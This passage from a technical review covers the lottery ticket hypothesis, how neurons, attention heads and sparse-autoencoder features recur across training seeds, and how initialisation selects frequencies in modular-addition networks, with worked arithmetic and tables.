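Gorbett and Whitley found 15 masks because they ran 15 searches. Arithmetic gives a better idea of how many there could be. In the subset-sum proofs, several random weights together stand in for one target weight. Suppose the target is 0.5, an error of 0.01 is acceptable, and there are n candidates drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each candidate has variance 1/3 and belongs to half of the subsets, so the subset sums follow roughly a bell curve centred on zero with variance n/6. The acceptable sums run from 0.49 to 0.51, a window of width 0.02, so

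number of good subsets ≈ 2ⁿ × 0.02 × (normal density at 0.5 with variance n/6)

For n = 12 the variance is 2 and the density is 0.265, which gives 4,096 × 0.02 × 0.265, or about 22.

| Candidates | Subsets | Good subsets, on average | Bits needed to pick a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4,400 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3.7 million | 8.2 |

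The last column measures how much information the search must supply, where each bit halves the possibilities. With 12 candidates, one subset in 189 is good, so finding one takes between seven and eight bits. With 30 candidates, there are about 170,000 times as many good subsets, but the proportion falls slightly, to one in 287, because the sums spread over a wider range. The search then needs about 8 bits. Writing down a weight between −1 and 1 directly, to the same precision, takes 6.6 bits, so selecting random weights requires no less information than setting the weight.

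Having many candidates makes it very likely that a good subset exists, but it doesn't determine which subset is selected. Specifying a subset of 30 candidates takes 30 bits. About 8 of those bits are needed to make the sum come out right, and the other 22 can be anything. This fits what Gorbett and Whitley found. The score seed can determine everything the task leaves open, so two masks can differ as much as random ones and still both perform the task.

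Winning tickets can be extremely numerous in a whole network and still be practically impossible to find by chance. Suppose the target has 100,000 weights and each has its own 12 candidates. On average, more than 10^133,000 masks get every weight right, but the chance that a random mask does so is about one in 2^756,000.

This illustration overstates what learning a task requires. Copying one particular network takes eight bits per weight, but many different networks can usually perform a real task. Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about narrow teachers relied on this flexibility, because most of the weights in their wide network could take any value.

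The counts are also averages, so they don't guarantee that any particular draw contains a good subset. If all 12 candidates are negative, which has a chance of one in 4,096, no subset comes near 0.5. *On the Multidimensional Random Subset Sum Problem* (Becchetti, da Cunha and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar estimate of the average count and explains why the average alone is not enough. Different subsets share members, so their sums are not independent, and one draw may have many good subsets while another has none.

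Da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem*, give a simple proof that bad draws are rare. Let v be the share of targets between −1 and 1 that some subset matches to within ε. Adding another random number makes new targets reachable, because it can join any existing subset and shift its sum. On average, the new share is at least

v · [1 + (1 − v)/4]

While v is small, it grows by almost a quarter with each new number. Once v passes one half, the share still out of reach, 1 − v, shrinks by at least an eighth each time, on average. The logarithm in Lueker's theorem comes from these two rates, which also mean that almost any draw with enough candidates contains winners.

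### Information from the data

If the random weights don't do the selecting, the training data have to. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turn this into a theorem about pruned networks. They define an effective parameter count as

(number of surviving weights) + (mutual information between the mask and the data)

Mutual information measures how many bits of the mask the data account for. By the theorem, a network that fits noisy training labels closely enough to have memorised some of the noise can respond smoothly to changes in its input only if its effective parameter count is large, roughly the number of training examples times the number of input dimensions. A mask adds to this count only if it depends on the data, and one that comes from training can add a great deal.

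Kumar and colleagues offer this as the reason tickets exist but nobody can find them without a lot of computation. Several methods try to choose a good mask before training, but Frankle and colleagues compared the most popular ones in 2020 and found that they barely outperformed random pruning. Trying every possible mask would not avoid the problem, because choosing the one that performs best on the data also puts information about the data into the mask.

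In experiments with small networks, iterative magnitude pruning produced networks that could memorise more noisy examples than networks of the same size pruned at initialisation. This evidence is indirect because mutual information is too hard to measure except in tiny networks. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, and it doesn't cover large language models, which are typically trained on each piece of text once and don't memorise noise in this way.

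### Width as more draws

The estimates so far are for frozen weights, but a wider network also gets more draws in ordinary training, because each hidden neuron starts with its own random weights. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* with a task called sparse parity. The task is like predicting whether a light bulb is on from the positions of n switches, when only k of them work and flipping any working one turns the bulb on or off. The network learns from examples that give the switch positions and the state of the bulb. This is hard because the positions of even k − 1 of the working switches give no information about the bulb, so the network has to use all k.

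They proved that, under worst-case noise in the gradients, training can succeed with probability δ only if

parameters × steps × examples ≳ δ × ½ × (number of ways to choose k switches from n)

If three of 200 switches work, there are about 1.3 million possible sets of three. A larger network or longer training can make up for having few examples. The alternative is to accept a lower chance of success.

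The luck comes from the initial weights. In one version, each hidden neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches, with almost no weight on the others. If s is smaller than k, a neuron is lucky when all its switches are working ones. With 50 switches, five that work and s = 2, the chance is 10 in 1,225, or about 0.8%. The chance that at least one of r neurons is lucky is

1 − (1 − 0.0082)^r

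which is 8% for 10 neurons, 56% for 100 and 99.97% for 1,000.

A lucky neuron doesn't yet detect the right combination. It starts with two of the five switches, and gradient descent still has to find the other three, which takes fewer examples than finding all five. Ignoring constants, Edelman and colleagues' analysis requires a width of (n/k)^s and (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. Each additional switch that the lucky neurons get right at the start therefore requires n/k times as many neurons and saves the same factor in data. Random selection and learning from data can replace each other here at a definite rate. (The proof covers even values of k and s, and shows only that a suitable subnetwork exists after one large training step.)

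They also trained about 200,000 networks on the task, 50 per setting. Wider networks succeeded more often, apart from small fluctuations, and in some settings the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as width increased. This also held with the standard initialisation, in which every neuron starts with some weight on every switch. In a separate test, they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, kept the five with the largest weights and reset those to their initial values. These five neurons learned the task quickly when retrained with different data seeds, while most sets of five neurons with new random weights did not.

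A search can try more random weights without a wider network. Gorbett and Whitley compared edge-popup with a variant by Chijiwa and colleagues that repeatedly gives some of the unused weights new random values during the search. On ImageNet, with 70% of a ResNet-50's weights removed, the variant raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.1%. Gorbett and Whitley's own method drew no new random values but raised accuracy almost as much, to 69.0%, by overwriting the lowest-scoring weights with copies of the highest-scoring ones.

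How much a larger network gains from its extra tickets depends on how ticket quality is distributed. Abram Demski made this point on LessWrong in answer to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked whether the lottery ticket conjecture would imply the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making networks larger is enough to keep making them more capable. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 independently drawn tickets is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it. If the distribution has a long tail, in which tickets ten times as good are only ten times as rare, drawing a thousand times as many tickets typically makes the best one about a thousand times as good.

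Another commenter pointed out that the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even if their quality followed a bell curve, the best of 2ⁿ independent draws would exceed the average by an amount that grows with the square root of n, the number of weights. Doubling the weights would therefore make that gap about 1.4 times as large. But real subnetworks overlap and are far from independent, and nobody has measured how their quality is distributed. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best ticket.

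The more winning tickets a network contains, the less its ability to learn the task depends on the particular random initialisation. In the switch example, whether a network of 100 neurons contains a lucky neuron depends on the draw, but almost every draw of 1,000 neurons contains one. The claim that success depends on a fortunate initialisation therefore fits large networks poorly. When there are many winners, whatever selects among them matters more. The data and gradient descent have to supply the information that makes a subnetwork fit the task, and incidental randomness, such as Gorbett and Whitley's score seed, can then determine which of the many suitable subnetworks emerges.

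## Whether neurons, attention heads and dictionary features recur across runs

Two runs can end with different subnetworks and still have the same features. To test whether features recur, researchers take each part of one trained model and look for a counterpart in another. The parts can be neurons, attention heads, or the entries of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Similarity scores for whole layers, such as CKA, can't show whether features recur because they don't pick out individual features.

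### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made the first large count of neurons that recur across training runs of language models. For each of two sizes of GPT-2, they ran 100 million tokens of text through five models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

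With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will correlate well by chance. To allow for this, they also multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them, and searched the rotated layer in the same way. A rotated layer carries the same information, but each of its axes is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The score for a neuron is

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated axis)

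and a neuron counts as universal if its score is above 0.5. By this test, 1.23% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, as were 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. If a neuron's best match correlates at 0.75, against 0.3 for the rotated axes, the neuron scores 0.45 and doesn't count, even though its counterpart behaves very similarly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on the five small models with three thresholds, at three points in training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed.

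| Training step | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 200,000 | 2.4% | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| 300,000 | 2.4% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes universal neurons nearly five times as common. The count also depends on the procedure. At a threshold of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues found more universal neurons than Gurnee and colleagues, perhaps because they compared models in pairs instead of averaging over four models, or because they used only 5 million tokens.

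The table also shows that most of these neurons appear early. At the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, their share was already 83% of its value at step 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others barely changed them. Taken literally, the second result means GPT-2 can do without about 94% of the neurons studied, which is hard to believe without a replication.

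The neurons that recur are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model tended to have one in all four, which would be unlikely if the matches were coincidences.

The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Sums of many unrelated influences tend to have this shape, so each of these neurons may mix many features. If so, the low count shows that runs mix features differently, but the features themselves could still be the same.

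### Attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a similar test on attention heads, with many more retrained copies. They trained 50 copies of each of 26 architectures from different seeds, except the largest, GPT-2 small, which they trained five times per configuration.

For a given text, an attention head produces a table showing how much each token draws on each earlier one. Bali and colleagues measured how similar two heads were by taking the cosine between their tables and averaging it over 100 texts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy of the model, then averaged those best scores.

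In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the last. The dip was larger in models with more layers. The middle-layer heads were also the least like their neighbours within a single model. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly.

The attention tables contain no negative numbers, so even very different heads get positive scores, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that two heads are 70% the same. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another always attends to the first token. Their cosine similarity is 0.68 on a text of five tokens, 0.54 on ten and 0.30 on fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as texts got longer, and some of that fall may come from the measure itself.

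The training method also affected how well heads matched across runs. Bali and colleagues trained one set of models with Adam, a common optimiser, and another with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads considerably more consistent in the 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights had less consistent heads, and AdamW limits weight growth, which may explain the improvement. How much a head depends on the seed can therefore vary with the training method, even when the architecture and data are the same and the models perform about equally well.

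The residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, was more consistent across runs than the attention heads. Part of this gap comes from how Bali and colleagues measured each one. They compared residual streams with CKA, which ignores rotations and can be high by chance in wide layers, but required each head to match one other head. Models from different runs may still write similar information into the stream while dividing the computation differently among their heads.

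### When heads appear, and where

Attention heads in different runs can have the same function, or develop at the same point in training, without being in the same place in the network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds at each size.

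In models of all four sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token tended to emerge around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text. One curve fitted to every run accounted for 95% of the variation over training. On average, the curves correlated at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads attended more strongly to the previous token.

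The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because heads in the same layer can swap places just as neurons can. The change of layer is a real difference between runs, because each layer works on the output of those before it and so layers can't be swapped. In these models the seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, so either could be responsible.

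Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, also tested the contribution of heads that help a model tell apart two senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance on this task rose sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, as the attention of particular heads changed, and disabling those heads lowered performance. Rivière and Trott repeated the timing analysis on all the seeds of the smallest model.

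### Two experiments with sparse autoencoders

If most neurons mix several features, comparing neurons may miss features that two models share. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used on a small transformer with 512 neurons, each vector x of activations becomes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and the f's say how active each one is. A penalty keeps most of the f's at zero. The dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has neurons, and Bricken and colleagues trained some with as many as 131,072.

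The autoencoder is also a neural network with randomly initialised weights, so researchers can test different things by changing its seed or the seed of the model it is trained on.

- **Change the dictionary's seed and keep the language model fixed.** The model's features are the same throughout, so any disagreement comes from the method of extracting them.
- **Change the language model's seed and train a dictionary on each model.** This bears on whether initialisation determines a model's features, but the two dictionaries would disagree to some extent even if the models were identical.

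Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two dictionaries trained on the same language model, rather than two language models. They trained both dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, both for the weights that detect it and for those that write it back.

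Two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia layer in separate runs shared only 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, so a single dictionary misses interpretable features that another would have found.

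Longer training raised the agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered it. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each input, showed less agreement than the older kind that penalises total activity.

At the low end, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds, also at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Their matching rule was strict, requiring two features to be each other's nearest neighbour, but a more likely reason for the low figure is that they trained each dictionary on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion.

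### Different axes for the same space

When a feature in one dictionary has no counterpart in another, the second dictionary may still cover the same part of the activation space. A plane is enough to see how. Suppose dictionary A describes it with the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), while dictionary B uses the same pair turned by 30 degrees, b₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and b₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). The activation (2, 2) is then

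2a₁ + 2a₂ = 2.73b₁ + 0.73b₂

Both descriptions are exact up to rounding, and both use two features. Whether the features match depends on the angle and the threshold.

| Turn | Cosine of best match | Matches at 0.7 | Matches at 0.9 | Share of the plane covered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 15° | 0.97 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100% |
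| 45° | 0.71 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100% |

The best match can be far worse in higher dimensions. If we rotate 100 perpendicular directions at random within the space they span, each original direction's closest match in the rotated set has a cosine of only about 0.25. No direction recurs at any reasonable threshold, even though both sets span the same space.

The early layers of Li and colleagues' image networks behaved similarly, with small groups of neurons dividing the same space differently from run to run. The correspondence is looser for neurons because each applies its own nonlinear operation, so rotating a layer usually changes what the network computes.

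Training that favours few active features should determine the axes in some cases. If every activation lay along either a₁ or a₂, dictionary A would use one feature per input and B would use two, so training would favour A. The axes become ambiguous when a model packs many features into a space with few dimensions. If twenty features lie in one plane, a dictionary can describe any mixture of them with two directions, and many pairs of directions would work.

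Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial data in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with their own directions and 20 confined to one plane, and summed eight to make each data point. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared in another dictionary only about a quarter of the time.

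### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on real activations from one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the dictionary's seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature.

The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. A stricter threshold for matching features moved some from stable to unstable in every type of dictionary tested. Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

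Dictionaries of the older type were much more consistent, with 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable when about 62 features were active at a time. But they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionaries, so part of the disagreement between seeds comes from fitting the activations more closely.

Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Automatically generated descriptions of the unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

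Unstable features spanned much the same space in different dictionaries, even though individual features rarely recurred. The main directions of that space in one dictionary accounted for the unstable features of another almost as well as for its own. This fits the rotation account, but the real space has many more dimensions than a plane. The unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and even two unrelated spaces of that size would overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports rotation as one cause of instability but doesn't show that it causes every case.

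### Features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a more concrete reason why some dictionary features recur, which is that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in the model. Transcoders are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing one set of activations. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained pairs of transcoders at five sizes, and the two in each pair differed only in their seed.

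| Dictionary size | Features shared between seeds | Share of the dictionary | Share of these that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

At every size but the largest, most of the features that both transcoders learned were neurons. This is expected, since both were trained to imitate the same layer, with the same neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons recur when the language model itself is retrained. So a feature found by two dictionaries trained on one model may not appear in another model.

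In TopK transcoders, the features that did not match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions. Their median cosine with those directions was 0.48, while for those that did match one it was near zero. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so features that stay near different random starts can't match each other. In a transcoder of another type, most of the features in use had moved well away from their starting directions.

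The same effect may explain a result in Borobia and colleagues' study, which also compared dictionaries for a language model before and after pruning. When 20% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were removed, between 73% and 84% of features matched, depending on the pruning method. Only 2.7% matched between two dictionaries for the same unpruned model with different seeds. Borobia and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the matches reflect real structure in the models, but the dictionaries they compared before and after pruning had the same seed, and features that barely move from a shared start would match whatever the model contained. That would also explain why rarely active features "survived" pruning much better than frequent ones, since a feature that seldom fires gets few updates.

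### Dictionary size

In the transcoder table, the percentage of features that are shared falls steeply as dictionaries get larger, but the number of shared features more than doubles. Paulo and Belrose concluded from falling percentages that dictionaries seem to diverge as they get larger. The counts suggest that larger dictionaries still have a common set of features, but add many others that depend on the seed.

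In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a stronger version of this view. They argue that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, a small dictionary should recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

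Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the agreement between dictionaries. These results support the idea that a model has preferred directions. However, the study varied the dictionary's size and data while keeping each embedding model fixed, so it doesn't show whether retraining the model would produce the same directions.

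### Dictionaries for different models

Far fewer dictionary studies compare separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description. But they say their universality results suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models.

Later work compares models of different designs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features from different language models by how well their activations correlated, then found that the relations among the paired features were highly similar in each model. This method measures how the paired features are arranged, not what proportion of all features have a partner.

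*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four language models into a common space and trains a single dictionary of 32,768 features there, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. The dictionary also worked on a fifth model without retraining. For 590 candidate features, the paper compared the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap (inputs on both lists divided by inputs on either) was 0.569, which means that two lists of equal length shared about 73% of their entries. The learned translation probably helps to line the features up, so this is stronger evidence that models can share a set of features after translation than that each model had the same features in its own activations.

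Comparing models of different designs cannot isolate the effect of initialisation, because the models differ in more than their initial weights. To isolate it, one would train two models that differ only in those weights, fit several dictionaries to each, and test whether dictionaries for different models disagree more than dictionaries for the same model.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

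A dictionary can produce sensible-looking features even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these dictionaries reproduced the activations about as well as dictionaries for trained models did, and they scored about as well on automatic measures of how easily a feature can be described.

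This may be because a random network still passes on some information about which word it received. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and the network can produce it without learning anything. This explanation is simpler than the one a supporter of the selection view might give, that interpretable features exist before training. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract features are.

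Recurrence between dictionary seeds does distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the features in a trained GPT-2 were stable. When they repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds and most features were unstable, although automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly. The reproducibility of the trained model's features therefore came from what the model had learned.

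## How the random start chooses between equally good solutions

Nobody can list the features a language model might have learned instead of the ones it did, so it is hard to say what its initial weights contributed. In a few small tasks, researchers know the possible solutions in advance and can check whether the initial weights predict which one the network learns.

### Adding with waves

The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2.

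A network can solve this by placing the numbers on a circle. Number a goes at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of p do. To pick an answer, the network can give each candidate c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. If p is prime, any frequency works. Since k and p − k give the same circle run in opposite directions, there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, which is 3 for p = 7 and 29 for p = 59.

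With a single frequency and p = 59, the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, almost as high as the right answer's 1. Adding waves of several frequencies widens this gap, because they all peak at the right answer but their next-highest values fall on different wrong answers. The table gives the scores for p = 7.

| Frequencies used | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Lead over the best wrong answer |
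|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Trained networks do something very similar. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer and found that it turns each number into sines and cosines at a small set of "key frequencies".

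The frequencies are equally good because relabelling the numbers can turn one frequency into another while keeping every correct sum correct. For example, multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns 2 + 4 = 6 into 6 + 5 = 4, and a wave of frequency 1 in the new labels is a wave of frequency 3 in the old ones. The full table of sums therefore gives no frequency an advantage, and neither does an initialisation that draws the weights for every number from the same distribution. The choice must come from chance, either in the draw of the initial weights or in the selection and order of the training examples.

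### Different seeds, different frequencies

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and six related tasks, with four seeds for each. The networks always used the same general method, but the frequencies they used differed from seed to seed. The paper calls this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features.

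The related tasks replace addition with other ways of combining two things. In one, the network takes two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and predicts the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The counterpart of a frequency is a representation, which assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a set of rotation matrices. The rearrangement task has six basic representations, not counting a trivial one.

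Unlike the frequencies, these six are not interchangeable. Across 50 seeds, two of them appeared most often: a one-dimensional representation that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Three others were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Quality doesn't explain these differences, because the networks learned the standard representation more often than a close variant that performs better for the same total size of weights. So the task and the training method make some features more likely than others, and the seed determines which of them a given network learns.

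Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the initial weights might contain lottery tickets that could be used to predict, before training, which features the network would learn. Later work on modular addition tested this.

### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, used p = 59. Their network first looks up a vector of 128 numbers for each integer, its embedding, and passes the two vectors through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The strength of frequency k in the embedding is

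signal = ‖ Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) · Eₙ ‖²

where Eₙ is the vector for the integer n. The signal is large if the vectors, taken in order from 0 to 58, rise and fall k times. In a random embedding, all 29 frequencies have roughly similar signals. By the end of training, three to five remain and the rest have faded almost to zero.

To test whether the initial embedding predicts which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues drew ten random embeddings and trained from each one 50 times, varying the other initial weights and the training examples. Across frequencies, the survival rate (the share of those runs in which a frequency remained) had a correlation of 0.85 with the initial signal. The embedding thus makes some frequencies more likely to survive than others, but the same frequency could survive in one run and fade in another that began from the same embedding.

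A correlation could still reflect some other property of the embedding, so the researchers also changed signals by hand before training. A frequency raised far above the rest survived almost every time, and one lowered far below the rest rarely did. When they built embeddings with only two substantial frequencies, the stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer it was in strength to the other. But training occasionally revived a frequency that had started with almost no signal.

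How fast a signal changes in the first few training steps also matters. Weight decay shrinks all the signals at first, and the ones that shrink least are more likely to last. A simple classifier given the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But at most five of the 29 frequencies usually survive, so always predicting "fades" would be right at least 83% of the time, unless the classifier was given equal numbers of surviving and fading frequencies. The experiments with altered signals are much stronger evidence.

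Ding and colleagues compare the strong frequencies to winning tickets. They trained a network, noted its two strongest final frequencies, then removed all the others from the initial embedding and retrained. The network solved the task with those two alone, and faster than the original had. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended up with at least three. As with pruning masks, they found the good pair from a completed training run, so this test doesn't show that they could have identified it from the initial weights alone.

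Another experiment shows that saying a random network "contains" a feature can be a weak claim. Ding and colleagues froze the embedding at its random values and trained only the layers above it. The error on new sums dropped sharply once the vectors had at least 59 dimensions, one for each integer. This is because, when 59 random vectors have at least 59 dimensions, one can find a direction along which they take any chosen set of 59 values, including a perfect wave of any frequency. A large enough random embedding therefore contains every circle equally, along with every useless arrangement of the numbers, much as a random network contains strong tickets for opposite tasks. A small difference in strength distinguishes the circles that survive ordinary training.

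### Competition inside a neuron

The competition can be worked out in equations for a simpler network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with no embedding and one hidden layer, in which each neuron has one incoming weight per number and one outgoing weight per possible answer. After training, each neuron's incoming weights formed a clean wave when plotted against the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and its outgoing weights formed a clean wave at the same frequency.

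Before training, the weights are random, but any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. For each frequency k in a neuron, three quantities matter:

- α, the height of the wave in the incoming weights;
- β, the height of the wave in the outgoing weights;
- D, the misalignment between the two waves.

If the incoming wave has phase φ, the neuron's activation includes a wave in a + b with phase 2φ, because the phases of the two inputs add up. The outgoing wave contributes most to the right answer when its phase ψ matches that, so D = 2φ − ψ. While the network's output is still small, the quantities change at these rates:

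rate of α = 2p · α · β · cos D

rate of β = p · α² · cos D

rate of D = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

Each frequency grows independently of the others because its equations don't include them. A wave grows when its two halves are roughly aligned and shrinks when D is more than 90 degrees. The misalignment shrinks unless α is more than twice β. Larger waves grow disproportionately fast because the rates contain products of α and β.

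An example shows how quickly this amplifies a small lead. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron are perfectly aligned, and α is √2 times β in both. The equations then reduce to

rate of β = 2p · β²

If the stronger wave starts 10% higher than the weaker one, it is twice as high as the weaker one once it has grown tenfold, and 11 times as high once it has grown a hundredfold.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial heights and misalignment. They prove that if all the waves in a neuron start at the same height, the one with the smallest initial misalignment wins with high probability.

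This partly supports the view that training selects among features already present, since each neuron's final wave is there at the start and its initial state predicts that it will dominate. But the other waves are there too, and gradient descent has to turn the mixture into a single wave. Tian's analysis showed that the task determines that the result is a wave. For this small task, then, the data determine which features are possible, the random start determines which one each neuron learns, and gradient descent builds it.

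The derivation assumes very small initial weights, training on every possible sum, and neurons that square their totals. The experiments used ordinary ReLU neurons, which set negative totals to zero. These behaved similarly but also showed traces of other frequencies, mainly at multiples of the dominant one. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the sums from training, each neuron first developed a noisy mixture of frequencies, with one stronger than the rest. By then the network had memorised its training examples. Weight decay removed the other frequencies later, as the network began to generalise.

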